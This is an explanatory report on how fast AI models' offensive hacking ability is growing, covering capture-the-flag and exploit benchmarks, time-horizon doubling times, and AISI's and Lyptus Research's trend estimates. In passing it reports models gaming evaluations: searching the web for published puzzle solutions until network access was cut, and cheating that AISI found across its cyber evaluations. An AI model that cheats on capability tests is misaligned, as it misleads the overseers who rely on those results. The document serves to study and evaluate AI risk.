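# How fast AI models are gaining offensive hacking ability, and how far the leading models are ahead of the trend

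## What is being measured, and what "ahead of the trend" means

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems by finding weaknesses in software, turning them into working attacks and carrying an attack through a network. Until recently, this took skilled people, such as security researchers, criminals, spies and the penetration testers companies hire to attack their own systems. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it without a person directing each step. A tester connects the model to a computer, gives it a goal and ordinary security tools, and lets it run commands, read the results and try again until it succeeds or reaches a set limit.

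Governments, AI developers and independent research groups run such tests on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Several groups have plotted the results over time and drawn trend lines through them, and models released since April 2026 have landed above those lines. But the tests differ greatly in content, and the trend lines differ too, so a phrase like "seven months ahead" means little unless the reader knows which test and which trend line it refers to.

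### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, crossing a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or run a program on a stranger's machine. Vulnerability discovery means finding such a flaw, often by searching a large body of source code. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to fix it.

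Exploit development turns a known flaw into a working attack. This can be harder than finding the flaw. Many bugs can crash a program, but far fewer give an intruder control of it, and getting from a crash to control takes different skills from finding the bug.

Even a good exploit usually gets an attacker onto only one machine, and the valuable data tends to be elsewhere. To reach it, the attacker has to find out what is on the network and move from machine to machine over a long series of steps, many of them dead ends. This takes planning and persistence more than clever coding. The attacker may not need a new vulnerability, since badly configured systems and reused passwords are often enough.

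Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits separately, because an attacker needs both and the public evidence for the two differs greatly in quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that most of them measure exploit development. As of June 2026, it knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that could still tell the best models apart. So when a chart shows a model far ahead "in cyber", the lead is mostly in writing exploits, and the model may or may not be equally far ahead in finding vulnerabilities.

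Whether a model is better at finding flaws or at exploiting them also affects who benefits. Maintainers who find a flaw in their own code can fix it, so better discovery helps defenders at least as directly as attackers. An exploit for a flaw that is already public mainly threatens people who have not yet installed the fix. But skill at exploits can also help with discovery, because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this skill partly explains why a recent model raised fewer false alarms when searching for flaws.

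OpenAI divided the subject slightly differently in March 2026, in the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviewed past cyber incidents that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and consistency. Consistency is not a stage of an attack, but it matters because repeated failures make an intruder more likely to be caught.

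### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the player solves a self-contained security puzzle by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the answer, and puzzles exist at every level of difficulty. Cybench, a public set, has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts its own tasks into four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". These tests are limited because each puzzle is designed to have a solution. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.4 card that CTFs cover scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills. They leave out deceiving people, coordinating a campaign and adapting to an opponent who fights back.

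Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities that maintainers have since fixed. CyberGym has 1,507 of them, and a model succeeds if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. ExploitBench has 41, all from V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has nearly 900 flaws, from V8, the Linux kernel and everyday programs, and gives credit only for running code. The choice of benchmark affects the trend, because a model that gets halfway up the scale on every flaw would get a respectable score on ExploitBench but zero under ExploitGym's rule.

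All three tests give the model a description of the flaw, so they largely don't measure whether it can find flaws itself. CVE-Bench, a set of 40 flawed web applications, can be run with or without the description. OpenAI chose the harder version, withholding both the description and the source code. But CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in them less widely useful to an attacker than flaws in operating systems.

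Past vulnerabilities are also weak test material because advisories, patches and write-ups about them end up on the web, and then in models' training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an example. On one ExploitBench task, the model failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different historical flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI concluded that such contamination may have inflated the model's result, and it built a second version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

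A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. It tests whether the model can move across a network, plan, and recover from mistakes. The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks in which the attacker starts with a foothold inside. OpenAI acknowledges similar limits in its own 15 range scenarios. They are not hardened targets, meaning systems with strong, up-to-date defences, where monitoring might catch the model partway through. They also lack the clutter of a network that people have worked in for years, which makes the right path easier to spot. A model that completes a range has shown that it can carry a long attack through to the end, but not that it could do so undetected.

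The most realistic tests use current software. In a laboratory, OpenAI's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unreported flaws in a widely deployed browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules forbade them to offer the model ideas or steer it away from dead ends. This restriction is sensible because human partners normally give such help in AI-assisted research, which makes it hard to tell whether the human or the model made the discovery. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a suite called FrontierCyber that consists of challenges on real software and hardware.

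These tests have gaps too. They target software in a laboratory, such as a browser, with no staff watching the network as there would be in an organisation. The targets are few, and testers withhold the products' names until the maintainers have issued fixes, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Once the fixes are out, the next model faces a different target. Testers may also remove the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* warns that its results were obtained without the protections OpenAI uses in deployment, so they describe the model's abilities rather than what someone could do by misusing the public product.

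The best-defined trends rest on some of the least realistic evidence, because fitting a trend requires many tasks of graded difficulty that stay the same from one model to the next. CTF-style tasks meet that requirement, but hunts for zero-days do not. AISI, for example, fits its trend to its suite of short, self-contained tasks because two ranges are too few to support one. The most realistic evidence therefore mostly comes without a trend.

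### What else moves a score

The same model can do well or badly on the same test depending on the conditions. One condition is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, which limits how long it can work. (A token is a fragment of text, in English usually a bit shorter than a word.) AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each task in its narrow suite and up to 100 million on its ranges. It keeps the smaller cap so that results stay comparable over the years, but says this cap understates what current models can do.

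Another is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its trend. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests used Codex, the company's coding agent, with up to 64 subagents working in parallel. A result from one set-up is little help in predicting what the other would have produced.

Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers had. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and developers sometimes give outside testers an early one. Testers received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview under the same name, and the later one was stronger. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument over whether the model was exceptional to people citing results from the earlier checkpoint.

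Scoring rules can matter as much as any of this. Under "pass@1", a score is the average success rate of single attempts. Under "pass@k", the model gets k attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore have about an 81% chance of passing a scenario in 16 attempts, the number OpenAI allowed on its cyber ranges. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI used pass@1 because it wanted to measure consistency. Pass@k is more informative about an attacker who can retry many times on a private copy of a program, while pass@1 is more informative about one inside a monitored network, who may get only one chance.

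A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The practical maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks turn out to be impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities it includes allow an attacker to run code in the default setting, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a full score. On a saturated test, a much more capable model can score about the same as a weaker one. OpenAI dropped both its CTF set and CVE-Bench from its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

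### A lead is a distance in time

Many of the trends concern a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The expert times come from timing security professionals on the tasks or asking them for estimates. A horizon of one hour at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model takes. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so a trend line should not mix the two.

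Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural measure of speed is the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. On a chart with release dates along the bottom and time horizons up the side, the trend line slopes upward, and a model ahead of the trend appears above it. The model's lead is the horizontal distance from its point to the line, not the vertical one. This distance is the number of months between the model's release and the later date at which the trend line reaches the same time horizon.

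In symbols:

lead = doubling time × log₂(measured horizon ÷ horizon the trend predicts)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a model's measured horizon to its predicted horizon is the number of doublings between the model and the trend line. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the model's lead in months. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 60 minutes on the day a model comes out, and testers measure 170 minutes. The ratio is 2.83, or about 1.5 doublings. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the model is about 7 months ahead of the trend.

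The vertical gap in this example is 110 minutes, which means very little by itself. If the trend had already reached 600 minutes and a model scored 710, the gap would be the same, but the lead would be just over one month. Percentage scores are an even worse measure because they bunch up as a test nears saturation.

If horizons double every 8 months instead, the same invented figures of 60 and 170 minutes give a lead of about 12 months. The lead is longer, even though the model is the same, because a slower trend takes longer to go from 60 to 170 minutes. In practice the difference can be larger, because a slower line will often also predict a lower horizon on release day. If both lines passed through 30 minutes 4.7 months before the release, the faster one predicts 60 minutes on release day and the slower one 45, so the lead over the slower line grows to about 15 months. Anyone quoting a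 lead ought to say which trend line it is measured against and whether the new model was included in the fit, since an outlier pulls the line towards itself and shrinks its own lead.

Errors in measuring a model's horizon also affect its lead. If the true horizon in the example were 85 minutes instead of 170, the 7-month lead would fall by one doubling time, to a little over 2 months. Any lead is also partly hypothetical, because on release day the model is being compared with a part of the line that is still in the future. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. A single model may land above the line by chance, but several in a row, by growing margins, would suggest that the line is out of date.

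Some groups combine benchmark scores into an index, which is measured in points rather than minutes and may rise in a straight line over time. A model's lead can still be calculated in months by dividing its gap above the trend line, in points, by the points the trend gains each month. For example, if an index rises 1.5 points a month, a model 6 points above the line is 4 months ahead.

### The models and their dates

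Because a lead is a distance between dates, an error of a month in a model's date is an error of a month in its lead. Dates have become less clear-cut, too, as developers now often give a new model to selected organisations before everyone else. These are the models that recur in the measurements:

- Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic: 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic: 7 April 2026. Epoch AI gives this as the day it went to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software.
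- GPT-5.5, from OpenAI: 23 April 2026, the date of the company's announcement as TestingCatalog reproduces it.
- Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic: 9 June 2026, the Tuesday before Epoch AI's analysis appeared.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI: 26 June 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported its introduction. This was a limited preview. Tabbit's *GPT-5.6* (2026) dates OpenAI's notes for the general release to 9 July.
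- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI: 3 September 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Selected organisations had it first and paying customers followed.
- Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic: 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.
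- GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI: 17 November 2026, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported.

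## Lyptus Research's timing of security professionals

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent group that evaluates AI models, introduced time horizons as a measure of AI. In March 2025 it reported that the length of software tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, applied the same method to offensive security in a study published in April 2026. Ten security professionals helped establish how long each task takes a human expert.

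In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) quotes the study's main result that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The two best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours.

### The 2025 forerunner

Sean Peters, who founded Lyptus, had first tried the idea on his own. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), he applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks, ranging from commands an expert types in about a second to a competition puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. He found that horizons were doubling about every five months, and that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software engineering.

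Peters, a software engineer, paid for the work himself and called it a rough research note. Each model got one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls (commands or other actions). The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed mostly to chance.

The human times were a bigger problem. Peters estimated most of them himself with the help of an AI model. The only recorded times came from Cybench, the set of professional CTF tasks, where he used how long the first team took to solve each puzzle in the original competition. A reader objected that this measures the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters agreed. He had also used those times to anchor his other estimates, so he said they might explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's.

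In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) announced that he and Jack Payne, a machine learning engineer, were reviving the project. Two grants totalling $73,000 paid for most of the work, according to *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research's appeal for further funding. Payne built the test software and managed the study of human experts. Lyptus Research sought these experts through *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, which offered professionals short-term paid work on tasks matched to their skills.

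### From task times to a doubling time

Lyptus started with tasks of widely varying difficulty. There were 291, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and Clark lists the seven benchmarks in the study. CyBashBench and NL2Bash mostly require a single terminal command. InterCode-CTF has beginners' puzzles, and NYU CTF has puzzles from university competitions. The other three are Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The difficulty has to vary this much so that both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2026 succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

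The researchers then give each task a human time t, which they either measure or estimate by comparing the task with ones that experts have done. Each model attempts the tasks, and the researchers record its successes and failures.

For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

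Here H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. A computer finds the values of H and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two increases difficulty as much as going from one hour to two.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to put students and questions on a common scale. They infer a question's difficulty from which students get it right. METR instead measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so a model's ability is expressed in minutes or hours.

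Suppose a hypothetical model has H = 3 hours and b = 0.7. A 45-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. A 12-hour task is two doublings longer, and the probability is about 20%. This model's 80% horizon is therefore about 45 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The last step is to plot the 50% horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential:

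H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d/D)

H₀ is the horizon on the fitted curve at the starting date, d is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. If the best model had a horizon of 45 minutes one January and 3 hours the next January, the horizon would have doubled twice in twelve months, so D would be six months. With more than two models, the points rarely lie exactly on one curve, so the fitted curve is the one closest to them.

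### Three hours, and two growth rates

Lyptus tested 15 models. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The six-minute difference is too small to rank one above the other. Lyptus gave each of these two models a budget of two million tokens, slightly less than the 2.5 million AISI allows on its short tasks. Both were above the 2019 and 2024 trend lines, so models were already ahead of Lyptus's trend before Claude Mythos Preview came out.

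The doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months come from fits that differ only in their start date. Horizons grow about 2.3-fold a year if they double every 9.8 months, since 2^(12/9.8) ≈ 2.3, and about 4.3-fold if they double every 5.7 months. Over two years, they grow about 5.5-fold at the slower rate and more than 18-fold at the faster one.

Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, of the 15 models, came out before 2024. They strongly influence the longer trend because they are so far from the other points, and they are also the hardest to measure. GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue a piece of text and were never built to operate a computer. In his 2025 study, Peters gave them examples to follow on the terminal commands and assigned them zero on every CTF task without running it. The zeros are probably fair, but they mean the two models' horizons depended entirely on very short tasks.

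Peters's doubling time of about five months covered the period from 2019, for which Lyptus later found 9.8 months. If the horizon had doubled every five months to reach six minutes in June 2025, GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 would have been a few hundredths of a second, but Lyptus measured 30 seconds. Much of the disagreement about the long-run rate therefore comes down to what an obsolete model could do with very short commands. Peters's five months and Lyptus's 5.7 months also cover different periods, so their closeness is weaker support than it looks.

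The 5.7-month trend is better for judging models released in 2026 because it uses only models that could attempt the whole range of tasks. However, it covers only about two years, and an error in one model's score would change it more. The same models would be further ahead of the 9.8-month trend. AISI has also measured doubling times of less than a year on its own tasks.

The level of the horizon is less certain than its recent growth. If Lyptus's three-hour horizon is projected back eight months at 5.7 months per doubling, the best models of June 2025 would have had a horizon of roughly an hour. Peters measured six minutes for models of that date. This tenfold difference must come mostly from how the two studies measured, including the human times, the choice of tasks and how much room the models had to work. The three-hour figure is useful for comparing models within the Lyptus study,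 but it should not be compared with a horizon from another suite.

### The ten-million-token rerun

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the model's token budget from two million to ten million. That is an increase of about 3.4 times, or 1.76 doublings, which equals about ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months, or seventeen months at one every 9.8 months.

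The figure probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The summary is weak evidence, and The Decoder's account doesn't include this detail. If the summary is right, the model kept all its first-round successes, including the lucky ones, and got a second chance at everything else. It would have achieved some of the new successes on a second attempt even with the old token budget.

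By a rough calculation, a second attempt alone would raise the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.4 hours, which is most of the reported gain in doublings. With two independent attempts, a model passes half the time on tasks that it solves in 29% of single attempts, since 1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5. On a curve with the slope from the invented example, b = 0.7, such tasks are 1.26 doublings longer than the model's single-attempt horizon. The true effect is probably smaller, because real attempts are not independent. A model that makes a mistake on a puzzle once will often make it again. Running every task afresh at ten million tokens, or rerunning the failures at two million as well, would separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the larger token budget.

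There is better evidence that larger token budgets help. AISI, working with Irregular, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than cyber evaluations typically allow. With the extra tokens, models solved tasks that no model had solved before. AISI adds that until about November 2025, a larger budget rarely changed results because many models got stuck early and stayed stuck.

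This history affects the trend line as well as the latest scores. If older models gained little from more tokens and newer ones gain a lot, a fixed cap lowers only the newer models' scores, and the measured growth is too slow. The Lyptus researchers drew the same conclusion from their rerun. But they reran only one model at ten million tokens, so there is no trend at that budget to compare its 10.5-hour result with. Measuring its lead against the two-million-token trend would mix two budgets.

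The 10.5-hour figure may also be partly extrapolated. In the unsigned summary, no benchmark includes a human time longer than 6.8 hours. If that is correct, the study had no task as long as 10.5 hours, and the figure is where the fitted curve would fall to 50% if it kept its shape. The rerun would then show that the model solved well over half of the longer tasks, but would give only a rough estimate of its horizon.

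### Ten experts and old puzzles

Timing 291 tasks properly would take several experts per task, because skilled people differ widely in speed and one person may happen to know the trick. Ten professionals were too few for that. Many of the times are therefore still estimates, but the professionals calibrated them, so they are much better informed than the 2025 estimates. Matching tasks to people's skills avoids slow times from experts working outside their field, but it also leaves only a few of the ten for each speciality.

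How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time and each model's lead over the trend would not change. An error that grows with task length matters more, because newer models are measured on longer tasks. If only the long tasks had times that were twice the true value, the corrected rise from 30 seconds to about three hours would be 7.6 doublings instead of 8.6, and the doubling time between those two points would be about 13% longer.

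Joel Becker, who works at METR, called the time estimates reasonable in a comment on Lyptus Research's funding page, and thought the work compared favourably with AISI's. He knows the method well, but he is not a neutral judge because he recommended the study's two grants. Jeremy Miller, a security trainer who worked on the study with Peters and Payne, describes it more modestly as exploratory research in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026).

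Another weakness is that models may have seen solutions to the older tasks. The NYU puzzles come from competitions held between 2011 and 2023, and participants often publish their solutions. Peters thought it nearly certain that many tasks in his 2025 suite were in the models' training data, and Lyptus reused the same five benchmarks. Peters cited research in which such contamination raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others. He also found that models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

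If the highest of those figures applied, Opus 4.6's true success rate on 3.2-hour tasks would be 36% instead of 50%. With the same invented slope, its real horizon would be about 1.8 hours, which would set it back nearly five months on a trend that doubles every 5.7 months. Contamination probably also makes the trend look steeper, because later models are more likely to have the solutions in their training data. GPT-2's training data, for example, could not have included a puzzle from 2023.

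### Too few hard tasks for newer models

The newest models Clark lists are from early 2026, so the study gives no horizon for Mythos Preview or any of its successors. The same tasks would be a poor way to measure them. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 reaches 6.8 hours in August, the top of the range in the unsigned summary. A model well ahead of the trend would reach that length sooner, and the fit could then show that its horizon is long but not how long.

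Peters and Becker both noticed this within weeks of publication. In comments on Lyptus Research's fundraising page, Peters wrote that the dataset "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets" and that the speed of progress had surprised him. Becker's best guess was that the most recent models would saturate all of the tasks, and he urged Lyptus to build much harder ones.

Peters thought isolated benchmark tasks can overstate what models could do against an organisation whose staff are defending it. His leading idea for the next study was to have AI agents and professional testers attack the real networks of consenting companies and compare the results. He put the usual price of a two-person professional team at about $30,000 a week, roughly two-fifths of the grants for the whole time-horizon study.

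## AISI's doubling times and the models that exceeded them

AISI, which used its own task suite and a stricter standard of success, also ran short of hard tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. It then tested two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and they performed well above both trend lines.

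A time horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 5.9. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

### From eight months to 4.7

The eight-month figure appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The horizon at 50% success rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so it already allowed for faster progress.

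The February estimate starts later, in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Moving the start date alone cut Lyptus's doubling time from 9.8 months to 5.7, and it may also explain part of AISI's revision. New models also came out between the two estimates, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The stricter success rate does not explain the revision, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

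AISI describes the change as an acceleration, and some of it probably is. But the two figures cover different periods, so they don't measure how much progress sped up between November and February.

### What a 16-minute horizon means

AISI bases these estimates on what it calls its narrow cyber suite, a set of CTF-style problems. Some require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Others involve web applications or cryptography.

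The full suite in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

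AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. It then estimates a horizon from the model's successes and failures, as Lyptus did, but defines the horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025 with a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI expects it to succeed on four in five tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if it has this set-up and token budget and the tasks resemble those in the suite. The figure is an average, since models fail some tasks that are quick for people and complete others with ease that people find hard.

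On the logistic curve that Lyptus used, the 80% and 50% horizons are related by

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the invented slope of the earlier examples, b = 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be about an hour. If the curve were half as steep, it would be about four hours. An 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope, and the slope is hard to measure once a model rarely fails.

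### Six long tasks, all solved

Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

A tester needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing in order to locate its horizon. Mythos Preview had no failures among the longest tasks, so the results barely distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of several days. AISI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing tasks and runs at random from the real results (here 1,000 times) and recalculating the horizon each time. The redrawn results also had no failures among the longest tasks, so they did little to limit the upper end of the estimate, and the error bars became very large.

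Six tasks are also too few to show that a model is reliable on tasks of eight hours or more. If a model could solve only 80% of such tasks, but solved those every time, its chance of solving six picked at random would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Even a model that could solve only 61% would get all six about one time in twenty. The estimates of how long these tasks take humans are also weak, because AISI has timed experts on only a few of the six.

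Uncertainty about a model's horizon also makes its lead over the trend uncertain. If AISI could establish only that a model's horizon was between 3 and 12 hours, for example, the model's lead over the trend line with a 4.7-month doubling time could vary by more than nine months. AISI wrote that the two models had substantially exceeded the trend but did not say by how many months.

The date is a smaller problem. AISI's May results for Mythos Preview come from the later checkpoint, which AISI received after publishing its first evaluation in April. If Anthropic finished that checkpoint some weeks after the 7 April release, counting from 7 April overstates the lead by that many weeks.

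AISI found that without the token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. The cap and the simple scaffold keep some failures in the data.

### A gap of three attempts

AISI also publishes success rates for its hardest CTF tasks, which it rates expert level. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4, which came out in March, scored 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

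All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. The gap between their scores is less than three percentage points, while the standard error of the difference would be about six points if all 105 attempts per model were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. The Decoder also reports that the gap is within the margin of error.

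Earlier in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a higher score for the model, which succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts with up to 50 million tokens for each. That score would put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. The gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models' scores.

The 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. It is 20 more successes in 105, or about three standard errors. For comparison, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025.

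The expert scores also help explain why the horizon is so hard to estimate. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, yet it failed more than a quarter of its expert-level attempts with a token limit 20 times higher. The two results come from different checkpoints, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that most of its remaining failures are on shorter tasks that demand unusual skill. Fitting a logistic curve depends on success falling as tasks get longer. If a model fails in the middle of the range and succeeds at the top, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a few results can shift its 80% crossing point by hours.

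### How firm the 4.7-month line is

AISI is more certain of the trend line than of how far the two models are above it. It fitted the line to only a few models, so one unusual model could have distorted it. To check, AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Even the slowest of these rates is much faster than the November estimate.

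Leaving out one model cannot reveal an error that affects them all. If the human times for the long tasks are too high, every refitted line will be too steep. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating could inflate scores.

AISI also compared its result with software engineering, using METR's data. It calculated that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months.

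AISI's and METR's doubling times are only half a month apart at 80% success, but they might not have been so close with another start date or success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 50% success, gives a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old tasks, and with a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, about a month longer.

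The comparison is still useful because two separate groups built the tasks and the skills only partly overlap. If AISI had happened to choose puzzles that suited the newest models, that would not explain the similar pace on METR's software tasks. But both groups' measurements are weaker for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Twenty times the tokens

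In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI estimated horizons at several token budgets instead of the one it had used before. For the best models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress on the trend of one doubling every 4.7 months.

The trend line for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the shallower line corresponded to a doubling time of 4.7 months, the steeper one would correspond to 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth a year. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate goes back to late 2024 and AISI did not convert the July trends into doubling times.

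Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts models off first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that only the new models can solve. For each task, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, or a little more slowly. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions.

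*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from 71 of AISI's CTF tasks for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even the larger budget understates their ability. Newer models solved more tasks, especially hard ones. They were also more consistent and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

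If the number of tokens a task needs rises in proportion to its length or more slowly, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so models must fail many of the longer tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens. Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

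The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it depends partly on the fitting method and is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May. At that time, AISI could not calculate horizons at large budgets because the models failed too rarely. For the July estimates it used a penalised fit, which pulls the curve away from extreme values when the data do not determine its shape. The 2-hour figure may look low for models that solved nearly every long task under the same cap. It probably reflects failures on shorter tasks, and perhaps the penalty, so it would be unwise to treat its distance from the May trend line as a lead.

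AISI does not appear to have updated its doubling time since then. Its list of posts up to 26 October has no later title on the subject.

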